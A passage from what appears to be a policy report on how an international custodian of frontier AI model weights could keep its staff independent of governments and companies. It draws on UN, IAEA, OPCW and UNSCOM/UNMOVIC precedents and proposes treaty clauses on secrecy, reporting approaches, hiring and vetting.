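The rule began as personnel policy at the League of Nations, whose Covenant provided for a secretariat but did not make it independent of governments. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961), a lecture Hammarskjöld gave at Oxford while he was UN Secretary-General, describes how the policy developed. The first plan, by Sir Maurice Hankey, to whom the Allied Powers had offered the League's top post, was for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, much as governments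 had staffed international bureaux before the war. Sir Eric Drummond, who took the post instead, built a single international staff. Arthur Balfour, Britain's member of the League Council, explained in a report that officials, once appointed, were for the time being "the servants only of the League of Nations".

League regulations then banned instructions from governments in almost the same words as Article 100. But Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany showed how national pressure could wear down this loyalty, so the Charter's drafters put the duty into the treaty itself and made governments promise to respect it. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States jointly proposed the rule in 1945, and the San Francisco conference accepted it unanimously.

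### What the IAEA added

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute follows the Charter closely, with two differences that would help a custodian. First, it bars staff from taking instructions from "any source external to the Agency", which plainly includes companies. A custodian needs a rule this broad because developers might press its staff as hard as governments would, for example to stop a competitor's home state from receiving a model. Second, it bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties.

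Article VII.G then provides that "staff" includes guards. Under Article IX, members may deposit nuclear material in the Agency's own depots. The Agency must protect this material against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, and must avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region. The founders were writing rules for something close to a custodian, and presumably saw that guards needed the same loyalty as scientists. A weight custodian should extend the definition to contractors, cleaners and visiting engineers, since any of them might get near the hardware.

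*The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) bar IAEA employees from giving any person or government unpublished information they know through their position, even after they leave. Employees may not accept pay, gifts or honours from a government without the Director General's approval. They may keep their national sentiments and their political and religious convictions, provided they show reserve and tact.

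The regulations also contain the oath, in which each employee swears to do the job "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to serve only the Agency's interests, and not to seek or accept orders from outsiders. The Director General says the oath aloud at a public meeting of the General Conference, where all member states are represented. Other employees say it in front of the Director General or sign it.

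The oath will not deter a determined spy, but it fills a gap in Article 100's ban on taking outside instructions. An engineer who favours her home state out of patriotism may have taken no instructions, yet she has clearly not acted solely in the organization's interest. A custodian would do well to move the duty to act solely in that interest from the staff regulations into the treaty, where an executive or a board could not quietly amend it.

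The secrecy regulation lets staff disclose information if the Director General authorises it, and UNSCOM's history makes this exception worrying. Rolf Ekeus used a similar power there when he offered to approve some of what experts told their governments. He may have had good reasons, but a rule that one person can waive gives no protection if that person gives in to pressure from governments.

### Secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention

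Chemical inspectors enter commercial plants and military sites, so the states that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention gave it a separate annex on confidentiality. The annex binds the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every post to have a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. Staff may not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after their service ends, and during their service they may not tell any state what they learn about another. The OPCW must also notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory.

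Each employee also signs a personal secrecy agreement, for which the OPCW (2015) has a standard text. It covers the period of employment and the five years afterwards. The duty in the annex has no end date, so it still applies after the agreement lapses. The lapse could matter if the OPCW wanted to act against a former inspector, because a contract binds a person more directly than a treaty, which primarily binds states.

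States must also protect the information the OPCW gives them according to its classification and, if asked, explain how they do so. They must help the Director-General to investigate breaches, though only "to the extent possible". When a breach involves both a state and the organisation, a special commission considers the dispute. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, an exemption that a state depositing weights worth billions would be unlikely to accept.

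The toughest rule on states concerns observers. A country that demands a surprise inspection of another may send an observer if the inspected country agrees. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), the sending state is fully responsible for the observer's compliance, even if nobody proves that it ordered a leak. It must also have penalties ready that are comparable to those for its own officials.

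### Who owes what to whom

Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, argues that staff and member states each owe duties to the organisation, which owes duties to both in return. On this reading, staff and states owe each other nothing directly, at least as far as independence is concerned, although Article 100 may at first seem to create such duties.

Tavadian reaches this conclusion by asking which law could govern a direct duty. If national law governed it, a government could enforce the duty in its own courts, and every official would work under the threat of being sued by their home government. International law could not govern it either, since it recognises individuals as holders of rights only in particular fields such as human rights. The International Labour Organization's tribunal warned in *Leff* (1955) that if the head of the employing organisation had to help one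 government investigate the loyalty of its citizen, he would have to do the same for all 72 member states, and no official could feel secure.

The line protects staff but leaves them dependent on their employer. Suppose a key-holder's government threatens to cancel her passport unless she delays a release. The threat breaks the government's promise under a clause like Article 100(2), but the government made that promise to the custodian and the other members, so she normally cannot sue. She has to report the threat to the custodian, which must then be willing to confront the government. UNSCOM's chairman needed Washington's help too much to confront the US government comfortably. A treaty could reduce this dependence by letting any member bring the complaint.

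The basic duty is uncontroversial. In 1954, soon after the McCarthy-era hunt for communists had begun, a UN advisory board published a code that grouped officials' duties under integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality. The code was not binding, but the UN later turned its standards into staff rules. Tavadian looked for the four principles in the rules of 35 randomly chosen international organisations, from NATO to a commission on bluefin tuna. Independence appears in all 35, and only seven lack one of the other three. The latest version of the code, the 2026 edition of the International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, still counts independence, impartiality and discretion among the traditions on which the service relies. A custodian can therefore borrow this part of its treaty almost unchanged. But UNSCOM operated under the same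 principles, which is a reason not to expect much from them alone.

### Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and the possibility of neutral staff

In September 1960, fifteen years after the Soviet Union co-sponsored Article 100, Nikita Khrushchev attacked the idea behind it. The UN had a force in the Congo, and the Soviet government accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of running it for the West. Khrushchev asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries, who would have to agree before the UN acted. He later told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". If he was right, no staff can be truly international, and it would be more honest to let each bloc appoint its own representatives and give them vetoes.

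Hammarskjöld answered in the Oxford lecture that UN officials cannot be neutral in the sense of never taking a side in a political dispute, because the Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give them contested tasks. But he thought they could, and must, carry out those tasks neutrally, without favouring any nation or ideology. Like a judge, an official may have sympathies and ideals but must not let them influence what he does. Two weeks later he told reporters that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

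This is a good answer to Khrushchev's slogan but a weaker one to a suspicious government. Hammarskjöld said that an official has done his duty if he follows the organisation's rules and knows himself to be free of personal influences, but outsiders cannot check what he knows about himself. The comparison with judges helps only a little, since judges usually give public reasons and a higher court can often reverse their rulings, while nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

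The UNSCOM case partly supports both men. Ritter's claim about private debriefings fits Khrushchev's remark. Tucker's milder account of the teams favours Hammarskjöld, as do the cases of Smidovich and Ritter himself, although Ritter is the source for both cases. The record suggests that some people can act neutrally under pressure, but that an organisation cannot count on it from everyone a government lends. Hammarskjöld would probably have agreed, since he warned in the same lecture that officials on loan, who depend on their governments for their next job, were in a different position from permanent staff.

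Khrushchev's remedy of three heads with vetoes would have both helped and harmed UNSCOM. A Russian co-chairman with a veto would surely have blocked the American takeover of the eavesdropping in March 1998. He would probably also have blocked the scanner missions of 1996, and perhaps told Baghdad about them, if Ritter was right about where Russian inspectors' information went. At a weight custodian, the same arrangement would let any bloc legally hold up a release owed to a member, which is one of the worst abuses. Khrushchev's suspicion still justifies a milder rule that no single nationality can release weights alone.

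Both men were arguing about the character of officials, which was only part of UNSCOM's problem. Even if Butler had been as neutral as Hammarskjöld wished, he might still not have known what the National Security Agency was withholding.

The lecture also gives treaty drafters a practical reason to define terms precisely. Hammarskjöld needed so much judgement in the Congo because the Security Council had told him only to take the "necessary steps" to help a government, which then split into rival governments with different foreign backers. A custodian's staff would be in the same position if its treaty promised a release whenever a supplier "withdraws service" without defining the phrase. The treaty should specify how many days without service count as withdrawal, who certifies them and what security the receiving data centre needs. Staff would then be closer to Drummond's League officials,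 who prepared and carried out decisions but did not make political ones. Some judgement would remain, but a home state would have less to gain by influencing it.

### The draft superintelligence agreement of 2025

The fullest recent treaty text on AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to halt dangerous AI development, but it would also create a partial custodian, because governments would have to give its Coalition Technical Body, on request, copies of models from monitored training runs, including the finished model.

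Readers can easily mistake what the proposed treaty provides for staff, because notes on historical precedents follow each article. One note describes the confidentiality obligations of IAEA staff and the criminal penalties they face for leaks. A footnote quotes the secrecy rule in Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute but omits the ban on outside instructions, marking the gap with an ellipsis. Neither passage is part of the proposed treaty.

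None of the fifteen articles in the proposed treaty itself requires staff to refuse instructions from governments or commits states not to influence them. The treaty does require the technical body to take precautions to protect secrets. Inspectors at training sites may not take away data or storage devices, and those on challenge inspections may pass on only pertinent information. The United States and China, the first two members of the governing council, would appoint the Director-General and could recall him or her at any time during a four-year term.

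Article X goes further and requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The researchers chose this because they expect both countries to insist on verifying compliance for themselves. Inspectors who openly represent the two countries would also have to approve the larger permitted training runs. This arrangement is closer to Khrushchev's model than to Hammarskjöld's, with two sides represented instead of three. It may well be the more realistic choice for checking a rival's compliance.

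A custodian could not work that way, because if it told two members everything, it could keep no secrets from the states most able to exploit a stolen model. Article XIII bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, so the weights themselves would presumably stay out of the exchange. But Article X has no stated exception for the weights, or for information about how the technical body protects them.

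The whistleblower rules would also need changing. Article X protects people who report violations to the coalition "or a Party", and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent them from reporting. That makes sense for exposing a hidden data centre, but an employee of a custodian could brief her own government and claim the same protection.

| Provision | UN Charter | IAEA Statute and 1975 regulations | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2025 draft |
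|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions from governments | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main text | No |
| Secrecy after leaving | No | Yes, in the regulations | Yes, plus a five-year personal agreement | No |
| States promise not to influence staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main text | No |
| Duty to report approaches | No | Only where immunity is at issue | Not in the annex | No |
| Ban on states questioning former staff | No | No | Not in the annex | No |
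| Remedy against a state | None specific to Article 100 | Suspension of membership rights | Special commission for confidentiality disputes | Sanctions and other measures, if the council agrees |

### Clauses for a custodian's treaty

A custodian's treaty could take its first three provisions from these precedents. The others need new wording. The published AI proposals do not provide it, so the suggestions here are inferences from the older treaties and from UNSCOM.

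The general duty should cover all four ways of serving a home state, including delay. It could read:

> Staff shall act only in the custodian's interests and under its rules, whether or not anyone has instructed them otherwise. They shall not copy, disclose, approve, delay or withhold anything in order to benefit a state or company.

**Secrecy after employment.** The custodian should adopt the OPCW's two layers, a treaty rule and a personal contract, but without the contract's five-year limit on secrecy. Knowledge of the vault's layout, its alarms and its guards' habits stays useful for as long as the site is open, even though a model may lose most of its value within months. The secrecy clause should cover only the custodian's secrets and let engineers use their general skills elsewhere, or good ones will not apply. It should prevent the head of the custodian from authorising disclosures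 alone. Staff should be able to report suspicions about their superiors to an oversight board drawn from several member states, a channel the Australian specialist in Baghdad needed in 1998.

**Reporting approaches.** Existing rules contain the beginnings of this duty. Tavadian notes that staff must already tell their employer when a state violates their immunities. A custodian could widen it:

> A staff member who receives a request from a government, or from anyone who appears to act for one, about the custodian's secrets or decisions shall report it within two days to the head of the custodian and to the oversight board.

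The report of an approach should go to two places, because a head who depends on the government involved might prefer to ignore it. The reporting clause may be the most valuable one, since it is much easier to prove that someone hid a meeting with an intelligence officer than to prove what they said there. It also gives honest employees a polite way to end such a conversation. People will not report approaches if doing so damages their careers, so the treaty should state that being approached is not a fault.

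**Questioning former staff.** Article 100(2) protects officials only in the discharge of their responsibilities, and these end when they leave. The chemical weapons annex forbids former inspectors to talk, but it does not forbid governments to ask. A custodian's treaty should put the duty on both sides:

> No member shall ask, pay or compel a present or former staff member to reveal the custodian's secrets, or use such secrets if it obtains them.

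The word "compel" matters because without it a government could pass a law requiring its citizens to answer. Debriefings are easy to hide, so many breaches would go unnoticed. The ban would still help staff who wanted to refuse. It would also prevent a government caught debriefing them from claiming, as American officials did in 1999, that the useful information it received was merely a bonus.

The treaty should also provide a remedy for when a state breaks its promise not to influence staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter sets no penalty for governments that pressure staff. When arrests of UN officials and other interference increased in the 1980s, the General Assembly repeatedly called on the Secretary-General to act personally to protect them, which left him to rely mostly on persuasion. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but only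 by a two-thirds majority. Under the 2025 draft, the governing council can call for sanctions, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a penalty against itself.

A custodian's treaty should let any member bring a complaint and should refer each complaint to an independent panel, with no vote for the accused state. While the panel works, the custodian should be able to move the people concerned away from the weights. A state found in breach could lose its right to claim models for a fixed period.

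That penalty would hurt a country that joined for access but do little to the country that supplies the models, which has the originals and could stop depositing new ones. A better penalty for a depositor might be to have it pay money in advance and forfeit it if a finding goes against it. Patell and Guest's doubts about escrow apply here too, since any sum a superpower would agree to risk might be too small to change its behaviour.

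A state's involvement is also hard to prove, because its government will always say that its citizen acted alone. A custodian could address this by following the OPCW's rule for observers and holding a state responsible for leaks by anyone it lends, whether or not it ordered them. But that responsibility would make the state want to supervise its people closely, which the rest of the treaty is meant to prevent. The rule therefore suits short technical visits better than posts inside the custodian. It should not cover directly employed staff, since their governments would then have a reason to demand a say in what they do.

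## Hiring staff: direct employment, secondment and the mix of nationalities

A treaty can forbid an engineer to take orders from her government, but she will find the rule easier to keep if that government neither pays her nor decides what job she has next. Whether it does depends on how the organisation hires her. Under secondment, a government lends the organisation an employee and expects that person back. A cost-free expert works for the organisation while a government pays the salary. Staff are often both seconded and cost-free, but some seconded officials are paid by the organisation and still depend on their government for a career. Under direct employment, the organisation chooses the person, signs the contract and pays from its own budget.

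### Why UNSCOM borrowed its staff

UNSCOM had urgent work and almost no money. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, its chairman complained in October 1991 that it had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. The UN had too few experts on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, so UNSCOM asked governments to lend theirs. The borrowed staff let it send a team to Iraq within two months of its creation.

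Governments still supplied most of the staff after Iraqi oil money had eased the budget problem. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) counts more than 60 people in UNSCOM's office in 1998, about 20 on UN contracts and over 40 on loan from governments. The monitoring centre in Baghdad had up to 100 more, and governments provided most of its inspectors and technicians.

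Free staff had drawbacks. Many countries sent their best experts at first but later offered less experienced ones. Until 1993, the experts on loan stayed between a few months and a year. Most visiting inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, because their employers at home decided whether they could come back. Their replacements had to learn about factories and officials that the previous team already knew.

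UNMOVIC also concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show objectively that people on loan answered only to UNSCOM. Iraq could therefore raise suspicions about their loyalty without evidence, and honest staff had no way to disprove them.

### What a home state can do to a seconded employee

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, joined the UN Secretariat in 1977 on a five-year contract, which the UN extended by a year, to December 1983. The UN paid his salary but treated him as seconded from the Soviet civil service. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from his government's service. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from its building.

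His superiors thought well of his work, and he asked for a permanent post. The UN refused to keep him. It argued that his government had released him for only one more year, so he could not expect a renewal unless all the parties to the arrangement, including the Soviet government, took part.

Yakimetz relied on a General Assembly resolution that promised "every reasonable consideration" for a career post to staff with five years of good service. The UN's Administrative Tribunal ruled against him in 1984. The International Court of Justice reviewed that judgment in an advisory opinion of 27 May 1987 and found, by eleven votes to three, that the Tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. The Court accepted that the Secretary-General had considered the request and had discretion to turn it down, but it did not say that governments may veto UN appointments or that the refusal was wise.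 Judge Stephen Schwebel, who dissented, thought that treating a government's consent as essential was incompatible with the Charter's rules on independent staff.

The case matters for a custodian because Moscow could influence the outcome without giving Yakimetz any instructions. It had seconded him to the UN, and the UN treated the terms of his secondment as a limit on his future there. Any Soviet colleague considering defying his own mission could see that he might lose his UN job.

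*Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976) describes an earlier case in which the UN showed a little more courage. It extended the contract of an official, Levcik, for a few months over Czechoslovakia's objections, but then assured the Czechoslovak mission that this was exceptional and that close consultation remained its policy. The Secretariat apparently did not seriously consider East Europeans living abroad unless their governments had put them forward, and only one Soviet national had a permanent appointment. These governments therefore influenced both who joined and who stayed.

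American practice was gentler but also tied staff to their home government. If a federal employee earned less at an international organisation than in his old job, the US government could make up the difference, but only after he returned to government service.

### The Amorim panel and resolution 1284

In January 1999 the Security Council asked a panel how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired it, and its twenty members included Charles Duelfer and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. The panel met for a few days in February and again in late March. Between the two sessions, the Washington Post published its report on the hidden antennas.

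The panel dealt with recruitment in two paragraphs of its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). It called for staff who were competent, impartial, committed to the Council's aims and, if possible, experienced in inspections. They should come from a broad range of countries "to the extent possible". Permanent staff would work alongside temporary ones, chosen where possible from a roster of specialists. Appointments of a year or more would follow Article 101(3) of the Charter, the UN's basic rule on recruitment, and all staff would have the status of international civil servants under Article 100. The UN would limit its use of cost-free personnel and employ more people directly "wherever operationally possible". All employees would sign an enforceable service agreement.

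The status was not new, since UNSCOM's seconded experts had already promised to take no outside instructions. The panel wanted to change who employed the staff, though it left room for exceptions.

The Council took up these ideas in resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999 with four members abstaining. The resolution required staff to be suitably qualified and experienced, to have the status of international civil servants, and to come from the broadest possible geographical base. It gave the chairman 45 days from his appointment to submit an organisational plan.

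Hans Blix's plan, which the United Nations (2000) issued in April, turned the panel's preferences into firmer rules:

- The UN would pay the staff and employ them on its own conditions.
- Specialists would complete UNMOVIC's training before they joined the roster, and would receive UN contracts whenever they served.
- Cost-free experts could work only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.
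- UNSCOM staff on government contracts would have no automatic transfer, but could compete for the new posts.

UNMOVIC could afford this because, as UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) notes, a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for it.

That June, Blix told Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Anticipating Inspections*, that some governments wanted a clean slate, but he wanted both new people and institutional memory. He thought it conceivable that some of UNSCOM's staff had held a second job with another agency. If he found anyone at UNMOVIC doing so, he said, "I will throw them out".

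UNMOVIC started with much less experience than UNSCOM had built up. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Most went after the Baghdad operation collapsed in late 1998, so the new hiring rules did not drive them out, although the rules did nothing to bring them back. UNMOVIC later estimated that it had kept perhaps a third of the experienced staff. According to a Washington Institute report from 2000, some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping knowledgeable arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC altogether, but Blix was resisting them.

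Direct hiring was also slow. Blix told Scoblic and Rice that UNMOVIC could not inspect anything before the end of August 2000, eight months after the resolution, whereas UNSCOM had needed only two months. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, which gave UNMOVIC time to train them for several weeks, compared with the few days to a week that UNSCOM's inspectors had usually received.

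The roster was the weaker half of the reform. A specialist from a government laboratory might hold a UN contract for one mission and then return to the same laboratory. The UN, rather than his government, paid him while he was in Iraq, but his career still depended on the laboratory. Only the headquarters staff, on longer UN contracts, had much chance to loosen their ties to their home states, and even they would eventually need another job.

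Governments also kept offering people. In November 2002 Luti, a Pentagon official, forwarded a draft letter to Blix (*NSC Papers on Providing Support to UNMOVIC*, 2002). The letter accepted Blix's determination to preserve the inspections' UN character, then suggested that an existing secondment protocol for serving American military personnel "could serve as a mechanism to provide you more U.S. personnel". A list of useful staff in the same papers includes interviewers, with the note "FBI Trained?"

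### Competence and geography

Article 101(3) makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. It also requires "due regard" to the importance of recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The UN may therefore choose the better candidate even if their country already has many staff, but it should not keep recruiting in the same few places out of habit.

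States care about the geographical rule because posts bring influence and information. The UN gave each member a target range of posts, and *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* gives the weights used to calculate it in 1975: about 72% for a state's contribution to the budget, 20% for membership itself and 8% for population. The United States had a range of 358 to 523 posts, out of some 2,400, and held 485. The geographical rule therefore favoured the countries that paid most. Some states had also made particular posts their permanent "preserves".

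A custodian should forbid reserving any post for nationals of one country. If the head of storage always came from the same country, that country's intelligence service could spend years cultivating likely candidates.

An agency can recruit from many countries even when few have the expertise it needs, as UNMOVIC did. Very few states had people who had produced chemical or biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons, and Blix expected recruiting from Africa to be especially difficult. Yet by February 2003 the 75 professionals at UNMOVIC's headquarters were of 30 nationalities. UNMOVIC found that people from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and a different viewpoint, which could temper their colleagues' judgments.

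Specialists from civilian industry would sometimes have been better experts than weapons inspectors. Buchanan, an UNMOVIC official, told The Herald about a plant that Iraq said produced single-cell protein. He said the UN sent the world's finest weapons inspectors, but specialists in single-cell protein would have seen in five minutes that the plant's layout did not fit that purpose.

### UNMOVIC's record in 2002 and 2003

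Iraq still accused the inspectors of spying. In February 2000, two months before Blix submitted his staffing plan, its vice president was already rejecting "infiltration by spies", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Appoints Head of New Iraq Commission* (2000). Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. On 5 January 2003 Iraq wrote to the UN about the "dubious character" of some inspectors' questions, Dawn reported. The next day Saddam Hussein said on television that the teams were doing "pure intelligence work". He complained that they were listing Iraqi scientists and asking about army camps and permitted weapons, RFE/RL (2003) reported. CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise* noted that he offered no specific evidence.

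Three weeks later Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, answered that UNMOVIC had 260 staff in Iraq, from 60 countries, who serve the UN and "report to no one else". He said he might not defend every question they had asked, but that Iraq knew the questions served no intelligence purpose. He also said that five inspectors had gone sightseeing at a mosque and set off a public outburst. Iraq's foreign minister replied, in Aldouri and Sabri (2003), *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, that the visit had been an undeclared inspection and that the visitors had asked whether the mosque had a basement. He also accused the United States and Britain of putting constant pressure on inspectors since 1991.

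These charges were weaker than those Iraq could make against UNSCOM. They concerned what inspectors asked, and Iraq did not produce a hidden device or an inspector on a foreign payroll. Iraq had made the accusation before UNMOVIC had a staff, and was never likely to withdraw it because of the staff's contracts. But other governments have to decide whether to believe such a charge, and the reform gave Blix a better answer for them than Butler had in 1999. Saddam's speech made no exception for any team, so UNMOVIC goes too far in claiming that its wide mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse them all of hidden agendas.

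In 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors out of the country. It later gave UNMOVIC access to every site UNMOVIC asked to see, promptly in all but one case. But by January 2003 American and British forces were gathering in the region, so better staff contracts can explain little of the improvement.

UNMOVIC also continued to accept some staff and equipment on loan from governments. New Zealand supplied a medical team and a communications team, and Germany promised surveillance drones and specialists to fly them. The medical team posed little risk. Making an exception for communications was riskier, given what American technicians had reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's video relays and how closely New Zealand's intelligence services work with the American ones. Nobody has shown that the communications team did anything improper, but a custodian should have its own employees run its communications.

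UNMOVIC's findings have proved fairly accurate. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that he presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. He reported that Iraq had tested two types of missile beyond the 150-kilometre limit, one of them to 183 kilometres. He also cited strong indications that Iraq had kept some anthrax after the date it claimed to have destroyed it, and said the anthrax might still exist.

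The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the invasion and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent by about 1992. Blix had therefore been right about the missiles and right not to claim that stockpiles existed, but his concern about surviving anthrax was probably misplaced.

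The hiring rules don't deserve all the credit for this. UNSCOM's borrowed experts had already overseen the destruction of most of Iraq's arsenal. Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's American deputy chairman and by then an adviser to the CIA, headed the Survey Group when it reported, and he delivered a conclusion that badly embarrassed the government he worked for. People paid by their home state can still do honest work, although the arrangement makes disloyalty to an international body easier.

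### Which posts need frontier engineers

A weight custodian would recruit from an even smaller pool for some of its work. The people who have trained or operated the largest models are mostly in the United States and China and work for a few companies. But most of the custodian's posts would not need that experience. The numbers below are rough estimates inferred from its tasks. They assume a professional staff the size of UNMOVIC's headquarters and exclude guards.

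| Work | Professional posts | Posts needing frontier AI experience | Suitable contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a deposited model is complete and genuine | 10 | 10 | One fixed term |
| Assessing data centres that would receive a model | 10 | 4 or 5 | One fixed term for AI engineers, career for others |
| Storage, encryption and alarms | 25 | None | Career |
| Law, training and administration | 30 | None | Career |

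About 15 people, a fifth of the professional staff, would therefore need to come from the frontier companies or somewhere very similar. None of them has to be a key-holder, so limiting the nationality of key-holders would not shrink the pool further. The storage engineers, the largest technical group, need skills in encryption and hardware security that banks and telephone companies in many countries also use. As with the protein plant, an experienced data-centre manager may be a better judge of a receiving site than someone who designs models.

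Ordinary UN pay would attract few of the 15. The UN ties professional salaries to those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one, whose main pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Matching that for 15 people would cost about $22.5 million a year, compared with about $12 million for UNMOVIC's whole annual budget after the war, according to the Arms Control Association.

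That looks extravagant for an international organisation, but it is a small sum for states that consider these models vital to their security. Some engineers would accept far less out of conviction. Even so, the custodian should set its own pay for these posts. Otherwise, many of the candidates it can afford will be people whose salaries someone else offers to pay.

### Contracts and life after the custodian

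The right length of contract is harder to settle. People on short contracts spend their last months looking for work, most obviously with their home government or a former employer. UNMOVIC saw an advantage in fixed terms because the chairman could decline to renew the contracts of people who performed badly. That power also gives governments a reason to lobby over whose contracts are renewed. Permanent posts remove that pressure, but an AI engineer who spends fifteen years guarding other people's models will probably lose the skills that made her useful.

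A single non-renewable term of five to seven years seems the best compromise for the frontier engineers, because nobody can then threaten to block their renewal. The storage engineers and lawyers can have careers at the custodian, since their work there keeps their skills current.

The frontier engineers will all need another job after they leave the custodian, so the terms on which they leave matter a great deal. An engineer should resign from her government or company before she starts, with no guaranteed return and no top-up to her pay. In exchange, the custodian could pay her full salary for a year after she leaves, provided she does not work for a member government or a company with a model in the vault during that year. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a year is long enough for the models she handled to lose most of their value. The custodian will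 lose some good candidates who refuse to resign without a way back.

The contract should also state that no appointment, extension or transfer requires a government's consent, even if a government proposed the candidate. Such a clause would have removed the UN's main argument against Yakimetz.

### Secondees from AI companies

A company that lends an engineer creates much the same problem as a government that lends staff. It pays her salary, may hold shares that she will receive only if she returns, and decides on her next promotion. She would have a reason to approve her employer's deposit too readily, and a chance to learn how a competitor's model works. A ban like the IAEA's on instructions from any outside source covers orders from a company, but it does not remove her interest in the value of her shares.

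Companies also answer to governments, as Anthropic had to when the American government restricted its models in June 2026. An engineer on loan from an American company could therefore come under pressure from that government through her employer, whatever her nationality.

The custodian still needs the depositor's engineers when a new model is deposited, because they know best how its files fit together and what it should do when it runs. They can come as visitors for a few days, under escort, with access only to their own company's model and no say in whether the deposit passes. UNMOVIC's rule for cost-free experts would suit these visits, provided that both the oversight board and the head of the custodian approve them.

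The custodian could train permanent staff from countries that have no frontier companies. UNMOVIC had trained 381 people by March 2006, and its roster drew on more than 50 countries. Trainees could practise on open-weight models, but learning to check a frontier model would take much longer than a few weeks, so the custodian should start hiring well before the first deposit arrives. If it waits, it will be in the position UNSCOM was in in 1991, with urgent work to do and governments offering experts free of charge.

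## Vetting staff and protecting them from their own governments

An engineer who has resigned from every other job could still be working for an intelligence service, so a custodian has to vet her by checking her background, finances and ties before giving her access to the weights. But governments hold the police records, tax returns and intelligence files that would reveal a problem, and the fullest file on her is probably held by her home government, the one she is most likely to favour.

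A clearance from that government also tests her loyalty to the state that issues it, when the custodian needs to know whether she is independent of that state. Someone secretly employed by her own country's intelligence service would pass easily. Her home state may still know about debts, convictions or links to a third country's spies, so the custodian can't simply ignore what it knows. In its first decade the UN came to depend on one government's files in this way, and this harmed its staff.

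### The drive against Americans at the UN, 1949 to 1953

The United States at first neither recommended its citizens for UN jobs nor cleared them. That changed in the autumn of 1949, according to *Circular airgram* (Matthews, 1953), a secret message from the acting Secretary of State to 62 American posts abroad. The State Department had begun to worry about Communists among the UN's American staff, so it secretly arranged with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to send him adverse comments on employees and applicants. The comments were extremely brief because the files were classified, which left Lie little means of judging whether they were fair.

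It is unclear whose idea this was. The National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to FBI records, reports that Lie asked for such clearances as early as 1949, despite objections from Russia, Canada and UN employee groups. Later in 1953, State Department officials were trying to work out how the arrangement had begun, and the department's historians found no record of it.

Lie did not believe he could dismiss people for being Communists, so he relied on other grounds in the staff regulations. In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York began investigating Americans at the UN, and congressional subcommittees followed. Several employees invoked the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination and refused to answer questions about Communist Party membership and espionage. Lie suspended them or put them on leave, and then dismissed them.

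Lie could act quickly. In one case described by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, an editor testified to the grand jury between 9 and 19 June 1952. After press reports that he had invoked the Fifth Amendment, UN officials questioned him on three days about his 1946 job application. He refused to answer some questions, and Lie dismissed him on 20 June, the last day of questioning. Neither this grand jury nor its successor had indicted anyone by November 1953.

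Lie also asked three lawyers, an American, a Belgian and a Briton, what he should do. They advised him not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged in espionage or subversion against the United States, or was likely to. They thought Washington should give him the information he needed but the decision should remain his.

### Executive Order 10422

President Truman turned this advice into a screening programme on 9 January 1953. Under *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953), the process began when the Secretary-General sent Washington the name of an American employee or applicant. Officials searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies. If they found anything derogatory, the FBI carried out a full field investigation. A board of American officials then decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the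 loyalty of the person", and the State Department passed the board's opinion to the UN.

The opinion was only advisory, and the employee could have a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses. But the board could withhold evidence on security grounds. It could also send damaging information to the UN before the hearing, without giving the employee a chance to correct it.

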